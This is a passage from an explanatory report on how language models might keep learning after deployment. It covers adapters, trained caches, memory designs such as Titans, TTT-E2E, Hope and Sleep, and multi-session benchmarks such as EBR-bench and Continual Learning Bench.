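After 100 updates, SCoL retained far more than SEAL but still did worse than a model that had never read the passages, so the updates lost more of the knowledge needed for these questions than they added. Always updating the last ten layers retained almost as much as SCoL, which suggests that the model's own choices added little to retention. Those choices mattered more for learning new passages.

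Results on longer texts were better. Wang and colleagues split each text into pieces of 2,048 tokens and updated the model after each piece, then asked a question about the whole text. On texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which required roughly 8 to 16 updates, SCoL scored 42.3%, while the original model scored 38.0% with the full text in its context. On texts twice as long, the scores were 37.0% and 35.5%. The test included only 40 texts in the shorter group and 20 in the longer one, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

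### A second network that writes the adapter

Ordinary context distillation can take minutes for each text. Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network to do it in one step. In their system, Doc-to-LoRA, the main model reads a document while its weights stay fixed. The second network turns the activations from each layer into the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. For a long document, it makes one adapter for each chunk and combines them into a larger one. The main model can then use the adapter to answer questions without the document in its context.

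The second network learned this by training on about 3.2 million texts. It produced an adapter for each text, and training reduced the divergence between the main model's outputs with the text in its context and its outputs with only the adapter. Unlike ordinary context distillation, this training changed the second network, which could then produce adapters for texts it had never seen.

Doc-to-LoRA used Gemma 2 2B as its main model. On 100 SQuAD passages, it reached 87% of the score the model got with the passage in its context, and it made each adapter in less than a tenth of a second. Ordinary distillation with 100 generated questions reached 65% and took more than ten minutes per passage. Distillation on the exact question used in the test reached 99% in about nine seconds, which suggests that the difficulty is mostly in preparing for questions one can't foresee.

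Doc-to-LoRA was less reliable with longer documents. It reached 86% of the in-context score on one set of questions but only about half on two others. In an easier test, the main model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. With the adapter, its recall was almost perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times what fits in its context window. Using the adapter also took less than 50 megabytes of extra memory, whereas reading a text of 128,000 tokens directly took over 12 gigabytes.

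The adapters can interfere with the model's existing knowledge. An adapter made from only the sentence "You are a useful assistant." halved the model's score on unrelated questions that it had to answer from that knowledge. The second network was trained only on questions about the document, and Charakorn and colleagues suspect that it learned to treat every question that way. They think adding unrelated questions to its training could help. For now, giving an agent an instant adapter for freight work might make it worse at payroll.

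### Training a stored context

One can also leave the weights alone and train the keys and values in the KV cache. A cartridge, described in *Cartridges* (2025), is a small set of keys and values trained until the model answers as if it had a whole document in its context. This has the same goal as context distillation, and a company could train cartridges when its computers are idle.

A model reads the document and writes the questions for this training. Some ask for a detail such as a date or name. Others require combining a fact in the document with one from outside it, such as the name of a chief executive's spouse when the document names only the chief executive. Such questions should make the stored knowledge more flexible, for the same reason that restatements help fine-tuning.

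A cartridge could save a lot of memory. If a 2,000-token cartridge could replace a 100,000-token manual in Llama 3.1 8B, the cache would shrink from 13.1 gigabytes to 0.26. The firm could load the cartridge for freight work and remove it for payroll without changing the main weights. But the model would still have to attend to the cartridge, which would take up a small part of the context. Charakorn and colleagues found that a second network can also produce such a cache, at least for recalling the hidden number, which a model did almost perfectly with texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

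### Dividing the work between prompt and weights

The freight rule and Halvorsen's code are easy to write down, but reading a badly scanned bill takes practice. Fast-Slow Training (FST), which Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, uses the prompt for lessons that are easy to write down and the weights for those that take practice. A separate model with fixed weights reads the main model's attempts, including its reasoning and any error messages, and suggests better instructions. The system keeps several prompts that work well on different problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the main model's weights for six steps while the model uses those prompts, and then the prompts change again.

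The researchers compared FST with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on Qwen3-8B. FST matched the best scores of reinforcement learning in a third as many steps on two tasks, predicting the output of programs and checking claims against several sources, and in about 70% as many steps on mathematics. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in steps, because improving the prompts also takes computation. At equal scores, FST's changes to the weights had also altered the model's answers less, with a KL divergence from the original model up to 70% lower. This supports Chan's idea that learning in context can reduce how much the weights need to change.

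FST helped most when the model had to keep learning. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model could hardly learn to check claims, and its accuracy fell to about zero. After FST on mathematics, it learned almost as well as the original model. In another test, the researchers switched tasks every 200 steps, from checking claims to predicting program output to physics. On program output, reinforcement learning alone started at 18.5% and never exceeded 21.1%, while FST reached 39.8%. These results concern skills, but three tasks are far fewer than an agent would need to learn, and all of them had answers that software could check.

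### Repeated summaries or an adapter overnight

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between training the weights and the methods assistants use today. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write ten simulated conversations between a programmer and an assistant, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long. They drew 1,146 questions from these conversations: 184 about the user's preferences, 154 about lessons from mistakes, and 808 about the project, such as which database it used. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered the questions, and Claude judged the answers.

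To test compaction, the researchers shortened the conversation to about a sixth of its length, a ratio similar to one a blog post had reported for Claude Code. They then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project and asked the questions about the original conversation. They did this three times, summarising everything so far each time.

Claude extracted facts from the original conversation and all three continuations, then wrote 20 short conversations about each fact. This produced about 18,000 training examples per project. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on them, then asked the adapted model the same questions with nothing else in the context.

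| Condition | Preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context or training | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| After three compactions | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Trained adapter | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation in context | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The first compaction caused most of the loss in accuracy, which fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. The trained adapter did better in all ten projects. Training took about an hour and a half on one data-centre processor, and Dennis and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs about $5 a night.

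This is good evidence that repeated summaries preserve details poorly and that an adapter can preserve most of them. It is weaker evidence that the details need to be in the weights, because the comparison leaves out retrieval and notes files, and real assistants such as Claude Code keep some notes outside the summary. The roughly 920 facts that Claude extracted from each project for training would have made good notes. At 40 tokens per fact, the list would take about 37,000 tokens, less than the original conversation. Since the model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with that conversation in its context, it might have done about as well with the list.

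The training data also closely resembled the test, since both consisted of short questions and answers that Claude had drawn from the same conversations. The high scores therefore show good recall but not necessarily better work. For example, answering a question about a past mistake might require naming the right Python function, but not using it correctly in a new program. Dennis and colleagues also didn't measure the adapter's effect on the model's general abilities or safety behaviour.

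The adapter also didn't have to retain facts through successive updates, because the researchers trained a new one on all the facts so far each time the history grew. This avoids forgetting, but training time grows with the history. If four conversations take an hour and a half, 250 would take about 94 hours, too long for one night. The firm would have to discard some material, train on more processors, or update an existing adapter and accept some forgetting, which SCoL reduced but didn't prevent.

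### Do these methods teach concepts?

| Method | What changes | Shown for | Successive updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on restatements | Weights | Facts and conclusions from them | 1 |
| SDFT | Weights | Facts and skills | 1 for facts, 3 for skills |
| SEAL | Adapter | Facts, and rules of single puzzles | 8 for facts, with gradual forgetting |
| SCoL | Chosen layers | Facts and questions about long texts | 100, with heavy forgetting |
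| Doc-to-LoRA | A new adapter per document | Mostly facts | 1 |
| Cartridges | A trained cache | Facts in a document | A separate cache per document |
| Fast-Slow Training | Weights and prompt | Skills | 3 |
| Overnight adapter | A new adapter each time | Facts, preferences and corrections | 1 |

There is much less evidence that concepts can be written into the weights. A concept should carry over to cases the training never mentioned, as from freight to customs duty. In the closest test, by Lampinen and colleagues, the model learned only which larger category a new kind of thing belonged to and had to work out that thing's properties. This remained very hard after fine-tuning on restatements, and having the articles in context helped little. Doc-to-LoRA reached 91% of the in-context score on a reading test that asks the model to apply background knowledge to a situation, but the text it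 had absorbed included the situation.

A model can also answer well while storing what it knows as separate pieces. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training had overcome the reversal curse, and found little sign that they store a single fact they can use in both directions. Their internal representations looked more like two separate entries, as if they had learned "Halvorsen's code is K7" and "K7 is Halvorsen's code" without connecting them. Restatements may likewise add a separate entry for each kind of question someone thought to include.

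## Can a model be built to update its own memory as it reads?

All of these methods require someone to run training as a separate job after the text arrives. Several research groups have instead designed models that change some of their weights as they read. Their main aim was to process long texts with fewer computing resources. The KV cache grows with the text, whereas a network of fixed size can take in any amount of text if some loss of detail is acceptable. The importing firm would care more about whether the weight changes lasted until Tuesday morning.

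### A memory that learns from its errors

The best-known of these designs comes from Google. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a small extra neural network, *M*, to serve as its memory. As in attention, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v* for each token. Instead of storing the pair, it trains *M* to produce the value from the key. The error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

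and after each token the memory changes as follows:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the memory's output was far from the right value. Behrouz and colleagues call this gradient "surprise", by analogy with people, who remember unexpected events better. *θ* sets how strongly the new surprise counts, *η* sets how much of the last correction carries over (momentum), and *α* sets how much of the memory fades at each token. The model recomputes all three for each token, so it could clear the memory by setting *α* to 1 when the subject changes.

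Suppose the text gives Halvorsen's ledger code as K7. To keep the arithmetic simple, the memory holds a single number *m* for Halvorsen, the key is 1, and a value of 1 stands for K7. We start with *m* = 0, *θ* = 0.25, *η* = 0.5 and *α* = 0. The gradient is 2(*m* − 1) = −2, so the first correction is 0.5. The next tokens are about something else and add no new error for Halvorsen, but momentum keeps applying the correction, halving it each time.

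| Token | Gradient | Correction S | Memory m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen's code | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1st unrelated token | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2nd unrelated token | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Many more | 0 | near 0 | near 1 |

If the code comes up again, the memory already gives the right answer, so it barely changes. If the model then reads 100 tokens about payroll with *α* at 0.01, *m* falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Behrouz and colleagues added momentum so that the memory would also store what comes just after a surprising moment, although in this simple case momentum only finishes storing the old pair.

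The model reads from the memory by passing it a query and using the output, which leaves *M* unchanged. One version of Titans processes text in segments, and attention covers both the current segment and the memory's output for it. Ordinary training sets everything except *M* in advance, including the weights that compute keys and values.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens and find hidden facts in long texts better than the designs they compared it with. But their largest model had 760 million weights, and other researchers have had trouble checking the results. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), which rebuilt the design from the published description, the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

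### The gist of a text without the details

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use a simpler rule. Their model, TTT-E2E, has no separate memory that stores keys and values. It continues its original training on whatever text it is given: it predicts each next token, and after every 1,000 tokens it adjusts its weights by

W ← W − η × (average gradient of the prediction errors on those tokens)

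Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so older text can affect the output only through the changed weights. Only the feedforward blocks in the last quarter of the layers change, and each of those blocks has a second, frozen block beside it to protect what the model learned before.

An ordinary model gains little from updating its weights as it reads, because it wasn't trained to learn in such small steps. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on every training text and adjusted the starting weights so that the model would predict well after the updates. In a toy model with no attention, the updates helped only slightly without this training, but with it the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

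The largest models had 3 billion weights and were trained on 164 billion tokens. On texts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens long, TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and its advantage held steady as the texts got longer. Two other designs with a fixed-size memory, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind on longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E read the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

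Part of the model's advantage appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so it can't come from learning from the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that it arises because the starting weights only need to suit the next stretch of text, since later updates can adapt them to the rest. Better evidence of learning is that the model kept pace at 128,000 tokens when its attention covered only a sixteenth of the text.

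What it learned did not include isolated details. In one test, the models had to find a passkey hidden in irrelevant text.

| Length of text | Share within the 8,000-token window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E's score almost exactly matches the chance that the passkey was still within the window. A model with the same window and no updates scored just as well, so the weight updates seem to have added nothing here. An agent built this way would still need a notes file for Halvorsen's code. If the accountant mentioned the code once in the morning, the agent would probably have forgotten it by lunchtime, though it might have become better at predicting what this firm's invoices look like.

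Hope, a later Google design that builds on Titans, does better on such tests but has a similar weakness. In texts of 16,000 tokens, it found a hidden number 78.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for a transformer. When the text contained several similar facts and the model had to pick the right one, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer 61.4%. A version of Hope that keeps full attention scored 60.8%, but its cache grows with the text, like a transformer's.

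A model can lose less by choosing what to train on. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model picks out the relevant passages, then trains only on those. This makes sense when the question comes with the text, but an agent reading invoices doesn't know which details it will need for later tasks.

### What happens when the text ends

Neither Titans nor TTT-E2E would retain the freight rule on Tuesday. TTT-E2E starts every new text from the same weights. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al.) classes both kinds of method as a form of in-context learning, because what the model has learned "does not persist once the current context is removed". The Titans paper's term "long-term memory" is misleading, since the memory outlasts the attention window but not the session. The accounting agent's harness would have to clear this memory too on Monday evening.

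Saving the changed weights to disk would be easy, but it is less clear that the model would keep working. Tandon and colleagues trained theirs for at most 128 updates in a row, and an agent that read 100,000 tokens a day would pass 128 updates on its second day. Their training gives no reason to expect the model to behave well after 10,000 updates. They do cite a somewhat encouraging result from robotics, in which a system that controlled a robot from video improved much more when researchers stopped resetting it.

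### Blocks that change at different speeds

Hope adds memory that changes more slowly than attention but isn't frozen like an ordinary feedforward block. It replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks, and a block with period *C* changes only at every *C*th token:

θ ← θ − η × (sum of the gradients over the last C tokens)

If the blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, a session of 100,000 tokens would update the fastest block 100 times and the slowest ten times. The fast block adapts quickly but soon loses what it learned. A slower block may still hold that knowledge, and the fast block can partly recover it if training has linked the blocks' starting weights.

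The full version of Hope also updates the weights that compute keys and values, which stay fixed during use in Titans. This lets the model adapt how it writes to its memory as well as what it writes, which seems to help with state tracking. Hope scored 100% at telling whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, while a transformer never scored above 46.4%.

Researchers can convert an existing model into one of this kind instead of training one from scratch. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, built the chain starting from their existing feedforward blocks, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. On three tests in which new categories of text, such as types of question from bank customers, arrived in stages, the converted models did better than both in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation.

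### Manchu, then Kalamang

The most relevant experiment required a model to learn two languages from material in its context: Kalamang, the Papuan language from the grammar-book experiment, and Manchu, which few people still speak. In the first condition, the model learned one language and translated from it into English. In the second, it learned both, one after the other, and then translated from each. The researchers compared ordinary in-context learning with versions of Hope that had one, two or three extra levels of memory.

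When the model learned one language at a time, every version of Hope did at least as well as in-context learning. When it learned two in a row, in-context learning fell almost to the model's level without any lessons. Each extra level of memory restored some of the loss. With three, Hope came close to in-context learning's scores on each language separately. Behrouz and colleagues present these results as a graph, without exact scores.

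They describe the drop as catastrophic forgetting, which is odd because a second lesson in the context can't overwrite the first. More likely, the model had trouble using the right part of a longer context, or the lessons together were more than it could handle. The patterns Llama retained in Kang and colleagues' tests were much simpler than a language. A model that handles long contexts better might therefore lose much less, but the experiment didn't include any of the leading models.

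The experiment also doesn't test whether Hope could still translate Kalamang in a new session, because the lessons and translations were part of the same run. In one version of the design, each faster block resets to its starting weights at the end of its stretch of text, so only the slowest block could carry anything into a later session. Whether Hope has lasting memory therefore depends on what its operators do with that block between sessions.

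### A model that sleeps

Slow blocks can lose knowledge too. If three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, they all update together at every 10,000th token, and any of them can then be overwritten. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) address this by having the model stop taking in new text and copy a fast block's knowledge into a slower one before the fast block changes. They call this pause "sleep", and it has two phases.

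The first phase, consolidation, uses blocks made up of several small networks called experts, with a router that decides which of them to use for each token. It has three steps:

1. The software computes the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It makes a student copy of the model in which the update has gone through and the fast block's temporary experts are empty. The student also gets a new expert in the slower block, made of two thin matrices like a LoRA adapter. The unchanged model acts as the teacher, and training adjusts only the new expert until the student behaves like the teacher.
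3. The software applies the update to the real model, clears the fast block's temporary experts and switches on the new one.

At the importing firm, the fast block might have learned the freight rule from Monday's bills. The student has lost some of that knowledge, so the new expert has to learn what is missing. All the older weights in the slower block stay frozen, so this training can't overwrite them. This is a form of context distillation, except that the teacher's advantage comes from its fast weights instead of text in its context.

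There is no outside data during sleep, so the teacher writes the practice texts. As in SDFT, the student also writes text of its own and the teacher's probabilities correct it. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained in this way had the knowledge but didn't use it well. They therefore added an imitation exercise in which the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and has to continue it. The reward is

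reward = γ × (1 if the meaning is the same, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) × (1 − edits / length)

where "edits" is the number of changes needed to turn one continuation into the other. If the two parts count equally, a ten-token continuation with the right meaning and two edits earns 0.9. The second part drops to zero if there are too many edits.

The second phase, dreaming, is a version of SEAL. While the model writes its study material, the router also brings in a random expert, so the material mixes the new subject with unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the "dreams" with the largest gradients, plus a few random ones, and tests and rewards them as SEAL does.

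Behrouz and colleagues tested the full method on SEAL's task of answering questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passage alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from dreaming, which Sleep took from SEAL. Behrouz and colleagues' own changes added two or three points. Zweiger and colleagues had already done slightly better on single passages just by having the model rewrite them, so for learning facts, the choice of study material may matter more than the structure of the memory.

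The other results are also modest or come from small tests. On the same kind of ARC-AGI-1 test as SEAL, Sleep succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 72.5% for SEAL, a difference of three attempts out of 40. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, consolidation alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, while a simpler form of self-distillation reached 76.6%. On the 2025 competition, the score rose by less than one point.

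Sleep did better on the tasks it was designed for. With three rounds of consolidation, a model that learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other translated almost as well as when it learned each alone. Ordinary fine-tuning and cartridges (trained caches) each did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages. The model also answered questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, though only after fine-tuning on that benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini failed on much shorter texts, but both models are long out of date.

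Google Research's blog post *The sleep framework* (October 2026) presents the method as a way for models to keep learning new facts without a fixed cutoff date. *告别知识截止日* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the post reports almost no drop in performance when the model learned several new languages in stages. This agrees with the paper, but removing the cutoff date is harder than learning two languages. A model that kept up with the news would have to sleep thousands of times, and its slower blocks would need room for more and more experts. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including spare experts from the start and switching them on as needed, which works until all the spares are in use.

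Of the four designs, Sleep is the one whose changes most clearly survive the session. The new expert stays in the slower block after the original text is gone, and Sleep clears only the temporary experts in the fast block. If the firm kept the resulting weights, the agent could start Tuesday with what it had consolidated on Monday. But the timing of consolidation depends on how many tokens the model has read, regardless of their content, so a correction from the accountant gets no special treatment unless it changes the fast weights more than a routine bill does.

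### A separate memory for every user

Lasting changes would also have to be stored separately for each user, or the importing firm's freight rule would reach other firms. In TTT-E2E's model with 760 million weights, 88 million (about 12%) change during use. At two bytes each, these would take up 176 megabytes per user.

| Size of model | Changing weights, at the same share | Storage per user |
|---|---|---|
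| 760 million weights | 88 million | 0.18 GB |
| 3 billion | 350 million | 0.7 GB |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 20 billion | 41 GB |
| 1 trillion | 116 billion | 232 GB |

Only the first row describes a measured model, and the last two are far beyond anything tested. Still, they suggest why companies might prefer adapters. Hu and colleagues' adapter for GPT-3 was less than a thousandth of the size in the table. Disk space for 232 gigabytes is fairly cheap, but a server also has to hold the weights in fast memory while the user is active. The Nvidia system with 14 terabytes could serve only about 60 users at a time, even if the shared weights took up no room.

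A designer could let fewer weights change, but the model may then do less well on long texts. When Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of their model's 24 layers, it did not keep up with full attention on longer texts, though updating six was enough. Sleep's new experts are much thinner, but the method also changes the main weights of the faster blocks, so each user would need a copy of those too.

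Training also takes a lot of computation. TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as an ordinary transformer on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of its training. Tandon and colleagues think that starting from a finished transformer would avoid most of this extra time, but they haven't tried it. Sleep took about four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of steps, though Behrouz and colleagues found it needed less time overall to reach a given score in mathematics.

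None of these designs has been tested on a model with more than 8 billion weights, and by early December 2026 no company had announced a leading model that uses one. AI companies publish little about how their best models work, so one of them may use something similar. The methods they have announced are closer to better note-taking. In November, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) described a process also called dreaming, but this one organises and corrects the memory that Claude keeps outside its weights.

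## What do tests across many sessions show?

An agent may keep its lessons in a notes file, an adapter or a block of slowly changing weights. In each case, the importing firm can judge whether the agent does Tuesday's work better because of what happened on Monday. Most tests of language models can't show this because every question starts from a blank context, but several groups published tests in 2026 that can.

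A test of learning across sessions needs tasks that have something in common. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) explains why questions from an existing exam are unsuitable, using the mathematics competition AIME as an example. Solving the first AIME problem hardly helps with the next, so even a system with perfect memory would show no improvement. The tasks must also share something the model couldn't have learned in training, and the system needs feedback, such as an error message or an accountant's correction.

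A rising score across sessions isn't enough to show that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Researchers therefore have to compare the system with a copy that they reset before every task. They should also retest the system on old tasks to check that new lessons haven't displaced earlier ones. Finally, they should have people do the same tasks, because if people don't improve, there may have been little to learn.

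### How much does memory add?

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the benefit of memory the gain. For each task,

gain = reward with memory kept − reward after a reset

Suppose the firm tests its agent on ten freight bills and gives it a point for each one it posts to the right month. An agent that starts afresh with every bill gets five right, because for those five the invoice and the unloading happened to fall in the same month. If the agent keeps its memory and the accountant corrects its mistakes, it gets eight right, a total gain of three points.

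To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average after resets) / (maximum − average after resets)

Here the gain is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%. A stronger model might work out the unloading month from the shipping papers and get nine bills right with or without memory, giving it a higher score but a gain of zero. The gain can also be negative. If the agent had noted "Ignore the dates on invoices" after its first correction, it might do worse than a copy without memory.

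A weak system has more room to improve, so it can have a high gain without being good. Asawa and colleagues therefore report reward and cost as well. The gain also doesn't show where the system stores what it learned.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI built a test called EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mainly by playing cards. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, needs little spatial reasoning and takes a long time to master. The test covers the first five in-game days, which contain 21 objectives and take an experienced person two to four hours. A model plays them ten times, and its score is the better of its last two games.

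The model's weights stay fixed from one game to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the harness compacts most models' contexts at 250,000 tokens, and models go through several compactions in a single game. By the second game, a model has lost most of the exact record of the first, but it still has the latest summary and a folder of notes that it can read and edit. Generality Labs, which audited the test, concluded that summaries and notes were the only plausible ways for a model to learn from earlier games, and Epoch AI agreed. EBR-bench therefore tests how well a frozen model can write down what it learned and use it later.

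Epoch AI measures learning by running the model again with only two games, both of which count, and subtracting the score in this short run from the score in the full run. A model that completed 14 objectives after ten games and nine in the short run would have a learning score of five. Both scores are the better of two games, because comparing a best score with an average would show learning where there was none. For example, a player who scores 8 or 12 at random averages 10, but the better of two such games averages 11.

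#### From no improvement to almost as much as people

In the first results, from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over up to 30 games. They stayed far below an experienced human player, who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

Most of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck is empty. An expert can limit fatigue to about 0.6 a round and play about 15 rounds a day, while random play incurs 3.5 a round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both incurred 2.1 a round, which left them fewer than eight rounds. The models also explored little. There are 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest may allow twice the score of the weakest, but every model used a single type in at least half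 of its practice games.

Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Even with this advice, the models played much worse than the player, so better note-taking alone wouldn't have been enough. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models were better at following specific steps than at applying general advice.

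In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's reports. It had found one card that let it bypass much of the game, including fatigue and the need to travel efficiently. The best human player had used the same card. This trick fits in one line of notes, and a clever model might find it in its first game, so Astra's perfect scores were weak evidence of learning. Epoch AI has since banned the card. Even without it, the best models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the top human score.

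Learning scores also rose. In July they were close to zero or negative. By October, several leading models were gaining two or three objectives from ten games, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained five in one experimental setting. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* later reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. This seems inconsistent with the result for Opus 5.5, but that gain may have come outside the standard setting, since Epoch AI also runs versions with subagents or with the banned card.

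#### How close is the comparison with people?

Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience, including with this game, and 13 of them stayed. It paid them $30 an hour, plus a bonus of up to 50% for high scores. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' interface and, as far as possible, got the same information as the models.

A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measured people's learning as the difference between their first two games and their final two. The players knew that the early games didn't count and may have used them to explore, which would make their improvement look larger. In the short run, by contrast, the models had to score at once. Both differences make the models look like slower learners than they are. In other ways the comparison favours the models, because people could stop before their tenth game and those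 who already knew Earthborne Rangers had less to learn. "Almost as much as humans" is therefore a rough measurement, but the change since July is much too large for these differences to explain.

#### More context didn't always help

EBR-bench also showed unexpectedly mixed results from longer contexts. In August, Epoch AI compared runs in which models compacted (summarised) their context at 250,000 tokens with runs in which they waited until it filled about 90% of their full window. The longer context raised Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points, or two and a half objectives. It lowered GPT-5.5's by 13.3 points, nearly three objectives, and three other models also did slightly worse. For these four models, summarising more often worked at least as well as keeping more of the record, perhaps because their accuracy fell as the context grew.

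The notes were often bad. Generality Labs found that models left contradictions in them and filled them with anecdotes rather than long-term strategies. It suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping notes in order part of the ability it wants to measure. But it accepts that the test probably understates how much models could learn from the same ten games with a better harness.

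### Six jobs with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, which is unrelated to *CL-bench* (the test with invented rulebooks), covers a wider range of work. Its 301 tasks are divided into six series, each containing a pattern that the system has to discover as it goes along.

| Series | Tasks | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in a program | 19 | How the code is organised |
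| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | How to combine studies with different definitions |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Its naming habits and data formats |
| Playing poker | 120 | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How sales grow at each shop |

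For each series, two or three experts in the field judged whether the work was realistic and whether a system with memory should improve at it.

In the database series, for example, a model can make up to 15 exploratory queries to answer each question about a collection of product reviews, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The database has odd conventions, such as a column called "vrf" that records whether a review is verified, and prices that are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that remembers these needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The researchers tell the model that a migration has happened, but it has to find out which of its old beliefs still hold. An accounting agent would face the same problem if the importing firm changed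 its policy on freight.

#### Plain context came first

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the test, publishes the latest leaderboard on its *Continual Learning Bench* website. The leaderboard ranks 12 systems, eight of which use either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Each system's cost is its average total for one run through all six series.

| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
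| Everything in the context | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Everything in the context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, with automatic retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 14.8% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE, with a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
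| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 12.0% | $27 |

A reward of zero means doing as well as GPT-5.4 with no memory, and 100% is the maximum. In the notepad systems, the model updates a set of notes that the harness inserts at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a document of lessons, called a playbook, and revises it after every task.

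The winner keeps the whole history in the context, without a separate system to manage memory. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems built to manage memory, but that is too strong for some of the comparisons. In their paper, whose figures differ somewhat from the leaderboard's, the gain with Sonnet 4.6 was 25.4% ± 3.6 for plain context and 23.9% ± 5.7 for Claude Code, so the two are effectively tied. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained slightly more than plain context. Its reward was still lower because GPT-5.4 generally did worse inside Mem0 without memories than it did alone. The evidence against ACE is stronger, since it cost more than any other system and gained less than half as much as plain context with the same model.

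The winning system also never had to end its session. The longest series has 120 tasks, and the harness removes nothing from the context unless the window is full. Continual Learning Bench therefore tests its top-ranked system on many tasks but in only one session. The result supports the case for long contexts over dozens of related tasks. It doesn't show what an agent would still know after its harness had cleared the context, which is when the notes in other systems would start to be worth keeping. Asawa also suggests that the series may have been too short to expose the limits of in-context learning.

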